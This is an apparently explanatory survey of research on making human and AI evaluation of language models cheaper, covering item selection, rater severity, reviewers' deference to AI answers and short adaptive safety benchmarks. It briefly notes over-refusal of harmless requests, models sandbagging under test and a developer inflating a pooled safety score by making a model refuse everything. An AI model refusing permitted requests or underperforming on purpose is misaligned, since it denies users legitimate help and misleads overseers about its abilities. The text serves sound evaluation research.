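The team tested the selectors on existing human grades from WMT's 2023 campaign, in nine language pairs, selecting 5% to 50% of the items. Random selection averaged a soft pairwise accuracy of 91.6%, and the best selector, metric consistency, averaged 93.4%. Accuracy rises slowly as people grade more items, so random selection needs many more grades to close this gap of 1.8 percentage points. The table gives the share of data each selector needed to match random selection. The summaries came from SummEval, a collection of graded summaries of 100 news articles.

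| Selector | Translations, graded by people | Summaries, graded by people | Summaries, graded by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Metric consistency | 71.4% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Output diversity | 76.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Metric variance | 81.0% | 82.8% | 84.7% |
| Metric average | 85.0% | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| IRT selector | 87.2% | 99.5% | 78.6% |

Suppose graders would otherwise read 200 random texts in 15 translations each, or 3,000 translations. With metric consistency, they would need about 143 texts, or 2,145 translations. At a minute per translation, that saves around 14 hours.

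The IRT selector did worst on both tasks that people graded, but this is weak evidence about adaptive testing. The selector chose all its items in advance, so no human grade affected which item came next. It also scored items by multiplying difficulty by discrimination instead of using Fisher information. This gives high scores to very hard items, even those that are too hard for every system. For a test-taker of ability 0, an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 3 provides almost no information but scores 6, while an item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0.5 is far more informative but scores only 1.

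In an appendix, Zouhar and colleagues tried a better formula, ranking items by their Fisher information summed over all the systems, but this did not help. It reached 92.5%, compared with 92.6% for the product. Part of the reason may be that the items were calibrated on few test-takers, only 12 to 17 systems per language pair. Metric consistency, the most successful selector, also has roots in psychometrics. Test developers have long checked whether people who do well on one question also do well on the whole test, and metric consistency applies the same check to translation systems.

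The appendix also covers a method that waits for human scores as it runs. It reached 91.2%, slightly below random selection. It was not an IRT method, so a proper adaptive test with human graders has not been tried here. Such a test would be awkward to run because organisers often send out all the grading at once to people who work at different times.

The last column of the table suggests another weakness. For the summaries, the IRT model was trained on scores from G-Eval, an AI judge. The selector did best when G-Eval also did the final grading, and saved almost nothing when people did. It apparently picked articles that separate the systems by G-Eval's scores but not by people's, although 100 articles are too few to be sure.

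Selection can start before any system has produced an output. Zouhar and colleagues trained programs on earlier campaigns to predict an item's utility from its source text alone. Selecting by predicted diversity required 78.7% of the data, almost as little as selecting by actual diversity, and selecting by predicted IRT values required 91.5%. Such predictions could help with live outputs, which lack earlier responses to calibrate on, but they work only for texts similar to those in the training data.

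None of the savings apply to estimating a system's average quality. Estimates from random items missed the true average score by 0.008, while estimates from the five selectors' items missed it by 0.028 to 0.055, because the selectors are designed to pick unusual texts.

### The quality of the metric and the time per item

Most of these results used MetricX-23, which was trained on human grades and was among the best metrics available for translation. Zouhar and colleagues tested 25 metrics and found that selection improved as the metric's scores agreed more closely with people's. Older metrics that only count matching words or characters did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. When the team ran metric consistency on the human grades themselves, it reached 96.2%. No one could do that in practice, since the selection is meant to avoid collecting all those grades, but it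 shows how much an imperfect metric weakens the selection.

A metric that misses one kind of mistake is more worrying than one that is generally noisy, because the selectors may pass over the texts containing that mistake, and people will then never see it. A safety team that uses an AI judge to choose what people read faces the same risk, and should reserve some of its human review for randomly chosen outputs.

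The figures so far are also per item, but organisers pay for graders' hours, so the right measure is information per hour. Graders took less than 10 seconds on some three-word texts and more than three minutes on some longer ones. Texts with low automatic scores tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.33), so a method that selects hard texts uses more of the budget per item.

Zouhar and colleagues therefore ran the selection again with an estimated time for each text, based on its length. All the methods improved, but random selection improved the most, from 91.6% to 93.9%, presumably because favoring short texts fits more of them into the budget. Random selection with time estimates beat every selector that ignored time. The best selector with time estimates reached 94.8%, so the lead over random selection fell from 1.8 percentage points to 0.9. The estimated times correlated at only 0.24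 with the real ones, so a team with good records of its reviewers' hours might gain more.

### Strict and lenient graders

All these comparisons treat the human grades as the truth. Graders differ, though, and some of their differences are systematic. The many-facet Rasch model extends the one-parameter IRT model with a severity term for each grader. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it in roughly this form:

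ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a grader gives mark k rather than the mark just below it. θ is the quality of the output, which takes the place of ability. δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on coverage than on grammar. ρ is the grader's severity, and τₖ is the added difficulty of reaching mark k. In their version each grader has separate τₖ values, which makes it possible to identify graders who avoid the ends of the scale.

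If the only grades are pass and fail, and δ and τ are zero, the chance of a pass is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − ρ))). Here are two summaries and two graders.

| | Strict grader (ρ = 1) | Lenient grader (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A (θ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Summary B (θ = 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Both graders are more likely to pass A than B. But if the strict grader reads only outputs like A and the lenient one reads only outputs like B, the worse system's outputs will pass 69% of the time and the better system's 50%. The model can correct this only if the graders read some of the same outputs, because otherwise a low pass rate could come from either a harsh grader or a poor system.

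Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained graders had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Three graders were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Among the language models, an older one called T5 had the highest raw average. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above even the human-written summaries. This new ranking is less certain than the differences between graders, because the researchers could not fit the statistical model to all the sources jointly. They fitted it to each source separately, and separate scales need not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept.

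A change of reviewers can also hide a real change in an AI system. The recruitment firm micro1 uses an AI agent to interview job applicants, and people score recordings of the interviews on qualities such as coherence and delay. Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 of these recordings in *Reliability of AI Agents*. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and took on about half of each batch. The second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower, which would have reduced the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. This flattened the raw trend, even though the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. Zhang and Esposito could separate the two effects because the first reviewer stayed on and both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches.

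Every second opinion on an output uses an oversight query that could have covered a new one. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) simulated graders who pick the better of two systems' outputs, and counted the judgements needed to identify the better system with 99.9% confidence. With one randomly chosen grader per pair of outputs, 338 judgements were needed, compared with 866 for a majority vote of seven. With one grader per pair, the number rose to 1,440 when the gap between the systems was half as large, and to 4,491 when it was a quarter as large. The simulated graders varied in skill but not in severity, which is reasonable when one person compares two outputs side by side, because a harsh grader is harsh on both. Where people mark each output separately, differences in severity matter, so a review team needs at least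 a modest set of outputs that several people grade.

For verdicts such as "faulty" or "sound", one severity number per reviewer may be too crude. An older model by Dawid and Skene gives each reviewer two numbers: sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs the reviewer flags, and specificity, the share of sound outputs the reviewer passes. A strict reviewer has high sensitivity and low specificity, while a careless one may be low on both. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) added item difficulty, discrimination and guessing to this model in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, because some outputs are harder for any reviewer to judge.

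AI judges need the same scrutiny. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a severity scale calibrated on more than 11,000 people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly stricter about what counts as hateful, and most models' thresholds depended on which group a comment attacked. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol shifted the average marks of four AI raters by 22 to 46 points out of 100. By contrast, the language model in *Judging the Judges*, a study of school writing, matched a human expert's overall severity. A correction for severity therefore holds only for the prompt and type of material used to estimate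 it.

### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

These models measure each grader's severity relative to the other graders, so adjusting for severity won't reveal a mistake they all make. Shared mistakes are likely when every reviewer sees the same persuasive answer from an AI system. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot (a GPT-3.5 model) for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read its arguments for both answers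 before the conversation.

The conversations raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the chatbot's answers would have given 75%. Participants who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but this overall difference was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments helped when the chatbot was wrong.

Each person saw exactly one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. As reviewers, these people would have had a sensitivity of about 0.38 to the chatbot's errors. Their specificity would have been about 0.82, because they also rejected some of its correct answers.

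The second experiment gave 106 freelancers much better conditions. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

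Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the wave that offered a bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. Each verdict took about 20 minutes and cost $17.50 in basic pay, but was no more accurate than accepting the answer unread.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Although the averages are equal, working blind has an advantage. Suppose an unassisted reviewer is right 73% of the time, the AI system is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewer will then disagree with 73% of the system's wrong answers. The system is wrong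 47% of the time when the two disagree and 11% of the time when they agree, so an overseer could send the disagreements to an expert. These figures are optimistic, because hard questions are hard for both and their errors will overlap. Still, it seems sensible to ask reviewers for their own verdict before they see the system's.

The models in these experiments are now old, the questions had only two answers, and few participants were experts. Newer systems might not make the task easier. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They concluded that the participants probably gained by using their own knowledge where they had it and deferring to the chatbot elsewhere. That advantage shrinks as models' answers become more accurate than their reviewers' own.

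### Whether borderline outputs deserve a reviewer's time

Choosing outputs by Fisher information favors close calls, which may be the outputs people judge least reliably. A summary with an even chance of passing may lie close to the pass mark, where reasonable graders disagree. This difficulty doesn't arise when there is an answer key, since an arithmetic problem that a system solves half the time is as easy to mark as any other.

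Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) provide evidence for this worry in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They took 180 pairs of sentences from a dataset in which people decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had already labelled each pair. All five had agreed on half the pairs, and one had dissented on each of the others. The researchers then collected almost 1,000 new labels per pair. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for the unanimous pairs and 0.43 for the others. Two-thirds of the new labellers agreed on 82% of the unanimous pairs but on only 61% of the rest. A single dissent among the first five labels was therefore a sign that people find an item hard to judge. A simple majority still settled about 96% of the pairs in both groups, so adding reviewers can often settle a borderline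 item, though it takes more of people's time.

How much unreliability matters can be calculated. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong verdict with probability e, equally often in both directions. The chance of a recorded pass is then Q = e + (1 − 2e)P, and the information in the verdict becomes

I = (1 − 2e)² a²P²(1 − P)² / (Q(1 − Q)).

With no errors, this reduces to the usual a²P(1 − P). At P = 0.5, an error rate of e multiplies the information by (1 − 2e)², so a 20% error rate removes 64% of it. The table compares a borderline output with an easier one, assuming that both have a discrimination of 1 and that the borderline one takes three minutes to judge and the easier one two.

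| Output | Chance of a pass | Reviewer's error rate | Information | Information per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 10% | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 20% | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Easier | 0.8 | 5% | 0.12 | 3.5 |

If reviewers never made mistakes, they should read a borderline output rather than an easier one. If they err 10% of the time on the borderline output and 5% on the easier one, the borderline output still gives more information per verdict, but less per hour because it takes longer to grade. If their error rate on the borderline output is 20%, it gives less information by both measures. An adaptive test for human review should therefore include an estimate of reviewer error that rises near the pass mark. Few teams will know this error rate unless they have some outputs graded twice.

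Avoiding every text with an uncertain score would also be a mistake. Zouhar and colleagues tested a translation metric that estimates its own error. Choosing the texts with the most uncertain scores gave a soft pairwise accuracy of 91.1%, about the same as random selection, while choosing those with the most certain scores gave only 85.1%.

An output that is borderline for a program may be easy for a person to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the marks that eight people and 17 fairly small language models gave the SummEval summaries. They called a judgement hard if the marks stayed far from the Rasch model's predictions after allowing for the summary's quality, the raters' severity and the criterion. Across 6,400 judgements, hardness for people and hardness for the AI judges correlated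 at only 0.145. When the comparison included just the three expert graders and the larger AI judges, the two groups agreed much better on quality, but the correlation in hardness remained about as weak.

The mismatch depended on which quality was being judged. The AI judges had most trouble with consistency, meaning whether the article supports the summary's claims, where 75% of judgements counted as hard for them and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people. A team with both kinds of judge could therefore give people more of the consistency checks and leave more of the coherence ratings to the AI judges. It is harder to predict which individual judgements will be easy for people but hard for the AI judges. Given one such judgement and one other, Cong and colleagues could tell which was which 63% of the time from features such as length and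 the number of digits, compared with 50% for guessing.

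## Short tests of safety behaviour: when one score hides several traits

Safety benchmarks give a language model prompts such as requests for help with a crime, and record whether each response was safe. An AI judge usually does the grading, because a benchmark can hold thousands of prompts. If ten well-chosen prompts could replace a thousand, people could read the responses themselves. Two studies from 2026 used the two-parameter model to see how much adaptive testing can shorten these benchmarks. In both, a pass is a response that the benchmark rewards, usually a safe one, and ability is the tendency to give such responses.

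### What the short tests achieved

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the remaining models and gave the ten a short adaptive test. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking by estimated ability with the ranking by percentage of safe responses on the whole benchmark. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

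The table shows the smallest number of items tested at which the adaptive test reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, it had not reached 0.90 at 3,000 items, the largest number tested. The last column gives the better of two random baselines, one scored by percentage and one by IRT ability.

| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items given | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
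| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The AIR-Bench result is the most striking, because six prompts ranked ten models in roughly the same order as the full 5,694. But a correlation of 0.91 still allows one model to be three places out of position and two others to be swapped. AIR-Bench also covers 314 categories of risk, and six prompts can touch only a handful of them, so the short test doesn't show where each model fails.

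Ability estimates can also separate models whose percentages are almost equal. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile dialogues, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The top of that range is very uncertain, because a model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items has given only one unsafe response. If every item had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, that model's ability estimate would have a standard error of about 1, compared with 0.16 for a model that scored 95.7%.

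In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. They calibrated on three-quarters of the models and, for the rest, mainly measured how far a short test's estimate was from the full score. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. These were HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful and that a model should answer.

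Some verdicts on a model's responses need a human reviewer more than others. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two AI judges to label more than seven million responses from 21 models. The judges agreed closely on how often the models refused harmless requests but differed substantially on how often they complied with harmful ones. A review team could leave most verdicts about refusing harmless requests to an AI judge and spend its own time on verdicts about complying with harmful ones.

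### Why random selection catches up

On HarmBench, 17 random items ranked the models slightly better than 17 chosen adaptively. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test led at first, scoring 0.71 to random selection's 0.46 after 19 items, but random selection reached 0.90 at about 556 items. In the second study, the adaptive test's advantage on the three benchmarks shrank to 4–21% at 25 items. By 50 items, random selection estimated the full score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

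Much of this happens because few items discriminate strongly. Suppose a bank has ten items with a discrimination of 3 and 990 with a discrimination of 0.5, all matched to the test-taker's ability. Each strong item gives 2.25 units of information and each weak one gives 0.06. The adaptive test uses the strong items first, while a random sample contains an average of one strong item per hundred.

| Items given | Standard error, adaptive | Standard error, random |
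|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

After ten items, the adaptive test has only weak items left, so forty more barely improve it. The random sample keeps improving because it picks up strong items by chance. Spagliardi and colleagues give this explanation for the AIR-Bench results, where the adaptive test's lead over random sampling had nearly disappeared by 38 items, with correlations of 0.94 for the adaptive test and 0.93 for the random sample.

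This explains why the lead disappears, but not why random selection sometimes wins. One possible reason is that the two scores measure slightly different things. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show that an ability estimate in the two-parameter model follows an average weighted by discrimination. The estimate is the value of θ that solves

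Σ a(x − P) = 0,

where x is the result on each item and P the predicted chance of a pass. A benchmark's percentage score gives every item the same weight. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* found accordingly that rankings by ability and by percentage drift further apart as discrimination varies more between items.

Discrimination varies widely on SafetyBench, but the weighting can't be the main problem there. When Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models by IRT ability on 3,000 randomly drawn items, the correlation was still 0.97. The problem must be which items the program chose. Their fixed subset of 3,000 items reached 0.91 when it had to draw evenly from four bands of difficulty, but only 0.82 without that rule. The unrestricted methods probably chose too narrow a set of questions from a benchmark that spans seven categories of safety, and they relied on discrimination values from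 only 19 models.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest expecting larger gains where discrimination varies more, but their own results fit this rule of thumb only loosely. SimpleSafety had the most uniform items and still gained a lot, while HarmBench had a moderate spread and gained nothing. A pilot that runs both kinds of selection would be a safer guide. It should draw several random samples because, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) points out, random selection often does well but is unstable. The figures above are averages over many draws, and a team that tests a model once would have only one draw.

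### Several traits under one safety score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption that a single trait underlies performance across benchmarks. They estimated a separate ability for each of 134 models on each of the eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis to look for a few unobserved quantities that could produce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%. The one-factor version fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, and the paper counts values below 0.06 as a close fit.

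They interpret the three factors as follows.

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a set of harmful requests in literary disguise, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
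- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. It correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The third factor is the least certain. Some statistical criteria supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the third factor could partly reflect the scoring method. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis of individual items for this kind of problem, since it can show whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or something irrelevant, such as formatting.

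The negative correlation matters most for a pooled score. Suppose a suite averages five benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones scores 81.7%. If its developer makes it refuse everything, its score rises to 83.3%, even though it no longer answers any harmless requests.

A mixed score is also harder to estimate from a short test. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without adjustment, 25 adaptive items recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counted as a high score on all three, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the full suite, the same reversal raised the correlation with 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any selection method gave. The reversed average is easier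 to estimate, but it measures how strict a model is and rises when the model refuses harmless requests, so developers should not try to maximise it.

Other studies did not find this trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across their 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation across 72 models, although stricter versions within the safest model families did refuse more harmless instructions. The strength of the trade-off appears to depend on the models and the prompts. Even if the two tendencies are unrelated, two scores are still needed, because neither tendency can be inferred from the other.

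### What a one-trait adaptive test would miss

Both studies ran most of their adaptive tests within one benchmark, where a single trait is a fair approximation. Fitting one trait is riskier when the bank mixes harmful and harmless requests. If most of the items are harmful requests, the trait will mostly track refusal. Models that score high on it will then answer harmless requests less often, so those items should have negative discrimination. Many fitting procedures, including those in both studies, allow only positive values, so the discrimination estimates for the harmless requests would be close to zero.

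With discriminations of 2 for the harmful requests and 0.2 for the harmless ones, the peak information is 1.00 for the former and 0.01 for the latter. The program would then select harmful requests almost exclusively, and the test would provide almost no information about over-refusal. These are the results of five models on OR-Bench, from Al Hasan and Biswas.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
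|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.7% | 88.9% |
| Airavata-7B | 88.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 70.3% | 99.7% |

A test that used only harmful requests would score the top three models almost equally. It could use dozens more queries to separate 100.0% from 99.7% while missing that Llama-3-8B refuses harmless requests about 14 times as often as Qwen-2.5-7B. It would also rank Airavata-7B above DeepSeek-R1-7B without showing that Airavata-7B refuses two in five harmless requests. The standard error would not reveal these problems, because it measures only uncertainty about the single trait in the test's statistical model. It would shrink with every answer until the test stopped as usual.

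Allowing negative discrimination creates a different problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one such statistical model to all the items, and its single trait was refusal strictness, with OR-Bench-Hard loading in the opposite direction from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. An adaptive test built on it would select some harmless requests but count each helpful answer as a sign of low ability. A language model that handles both kinds of request well could get the same middling estimate as one that handles both badly.

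The simplest remedy is to test each trait separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The tests ranked the models with a correlation of 0.94 for refusal strictness (0.90 for random items), 0.83 for truthfulness (0.67) and 0.89 for contextual harm (0.87), so careful item selection helped mainly with truthfulness. When the researchers spread the same number of items over one pooled test of all eight benchmarks, the correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Reading all 75 responses from the three tests at two minutes each would take two and a half hours per model.

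A single adaptive test could instead estimate several traits, using a rule such as D-optimality to divide the questions among them. This requires more calibration data, because each item needs a separate discrimination parameter for every trait. tinyBenchmarks estimated up to 15 traits from only 395 models. Li and colleagues, who built ATLAS, found that tinyBenchmarks fitted badly on every benchmark they checked.

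### Calibration from a few dozen models

Even one discrimination value per item is hard to estimate from so few test-takers. Suppose four models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and on some item the two weaker ones fail and the two stronger ones pass. With a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, the probability of these results is 0.48. With a discrimination of 10 it is 0.99, and it keeps rising towards 1 as discrimination increases, so an estimate based on the data alone grows without limit. In a large group, at least one model usually breaks the pattern, which keeps the estimate finite. In a small group, ordinary items can seem to separate weaker from stronger models perfectly just by luck, and an adaptive test picks those items first.

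Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They randomly divided their models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept on average 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the team regularized the estimates with prior distributions, which pull extreme values towards ordinary ones, the items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

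An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination gives about 8% of the expected information, if its difficulty is still well matched. An adaptive test made of such items might report a standard error of 0.3 when the real one was about 1.1. If the items kept 68% of their discrimination, the real standard error would be about 0.44, still about 50% larger than the reported one. Calibrating on all the models, instead of half of them, should reduce the gap further.

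Spagliardi and colleagues also used a prior on discrimination, but after setting aside ten models they calibrated SafetyBench and WMDP on 19 models each. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that errors in item estimates fall with the square root of the number of models, at least from 100 models upwards. If this also holds for smaller groups, errors on SafetyBench would be about twice as large as on AIR-Bench, which had 72 models for calibration. Asking one model the same question many times does not solve the problem, because it makes that model's result more stable without adding another model to the calibration.

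The fitting method also matters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four methods under 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* The classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods that scale up can give unreliable item values and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. Both situations are common in safety testing, where many models score close to perfect.

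The number of models also overstates the number of independent test-takers. Of the 192 models in the larger study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them. Random splits will usually leave models closely related to the tested ones in the calibration group, so the reported results are probably better than a team would get with a model from a new developer.

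A team with few models might do better without IRT. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose questions that relate closely to the full score but overlap little with each other, then used regression to predict it. With 30 models to learn from and 5% of the questions, their predictions were more accurate than those of the IRT methods they tested. Their method also performed poorly with very few models. They tested it on capability benchmarks, so its value for safety tests is unproven.

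### What a benchmark score leaves open about deployment

In both studies, a short test succeeds if it reproduces the result of the long one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such a match doesn't prove that a good score means safe behaviour in real use, or that the chosen items will still separate future models. The comparison also assumes that models behave normally under test, and the same paper's experiments on sandbagging examine what happens when they don't.

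Some benchmarks are only distantly related to safe behaviour. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as safe. A model can therefore score well through ignorance, even if it would help someone who asked. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduce graded verdicts to safe or unsafe, so a slightly careless response counts the same as a recipe for a poison.

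Users also phrase requests in ways that benchmarks do not include. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that over-refusal benchmarks mostly test each prompt on its own. They can measure how often a model refuses, but not whether slightly rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would reverse the model's decision. A shorter test has even fewer prompts in which such a reversal could appear.

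Finally, the benchmarks in both studies test a model's response to a prompt, while many deployed models work inside software that lets them use tools and act in steps. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models running as scientific agents. In several cases where harmful requests succeeded much more often, refusal rates also fell. But one system, DrugAgent, refused only 8.7% of requests on average, and harmful requests succeeded just 1.3% of the time, so about 90% ended in neither a refusal nor a success. DrugAgent would look unsafe on a benchmark that counts refusals and very safe on one that counts successful attacks. Someone would have to read its outputs to tell whether it was being careful or was bad at the task.

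## Repeated tests of a changing AI agent: when old calibration stops fitting

Developers keep changing AI agents (systems that use tools and act in steps) after users have started to rely on them. A new language model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool can each alter an agent's behaviour, so the agent needs retesting. The changes are not always improvements. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that the estimated ability of successive versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November.

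Every past test of an agent supplies results for calibration, so repeated testing seems to suit adaptive methods. But those results come from older versions of the agent, and the difficulties estimated from them may not fit the current one.

### An analytics agent tested 574 times

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers plain-language questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. Analysts at the company wrote 519 test questions, and an automated grader marks each answer pass or fail. A full run takes about three hours. The study uses the results of 574 runs over 52 days. It calibrates on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and uses the other 287 to compare ways of shortening the test.

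The one-trait adaptive test used the Rasch model and picked questions by Fisher information. The several-trait test modeled each run with two to 15 abilities, gave each question a separate discrimination for every ability, and picked questions by D-optimality. She and Lin also built a simpler, fixed subset by sorting the questions by difficulty, cutting the list into equal bands and taking the middle question from each. For the random baseline, the estimate was the percentage of passes. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate for all 519 questions, in percentage points.

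| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one trait | Adaptive, several traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The one-trait adaptive test did clearly worse than random selection with 50 questions and no better than it with 100. The several-trait test did best at every length. With 100 questions, it was about as accurate as random selection with 180, and it ranked the runs better than random selection with 100 (a Spearman correlation of 0.954 against 0.911).

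It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from choosing the questions well. The several-trait test also let discrimination vary between questions, unlike the Rasch model, and used past results to predict the answers to unasked questions, which the random baseline did not do. A fairer baseline would have asked randomly chosen questions and predicted the remaining answers in the same way.

The company adopted the fixed subset even though it was less accurate. Its evaluation system runs many questions in parallel, while an adaptive test has to wait for answers before choosing the next question. Asking the same questions every time also lets developers see which ones a new version has started to fail.

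### From the chosen questions to the whole set

An adaptive test favours questions that the agent has about an even chance of passing. The agent's raw pass rate therefore tends towards 50%, whatever it would score on the full set of questions.

Suppose a bank of 100 questions, all with a discrimination of 1, has 60 easy questions (difficulty −1), 30 medium ones (difficulty 1) and 10 hard ones (difficulty 3). An agent of ability 1 has a 0.88 chance of passing each easy question, 0.50 for each medium one and 0.12 for each hard one, so it should pass about 69 of the 100. A 30-question adaptive test would concentrate on the medium questions, and the agent would pass about 15 of the 30, or 50%.

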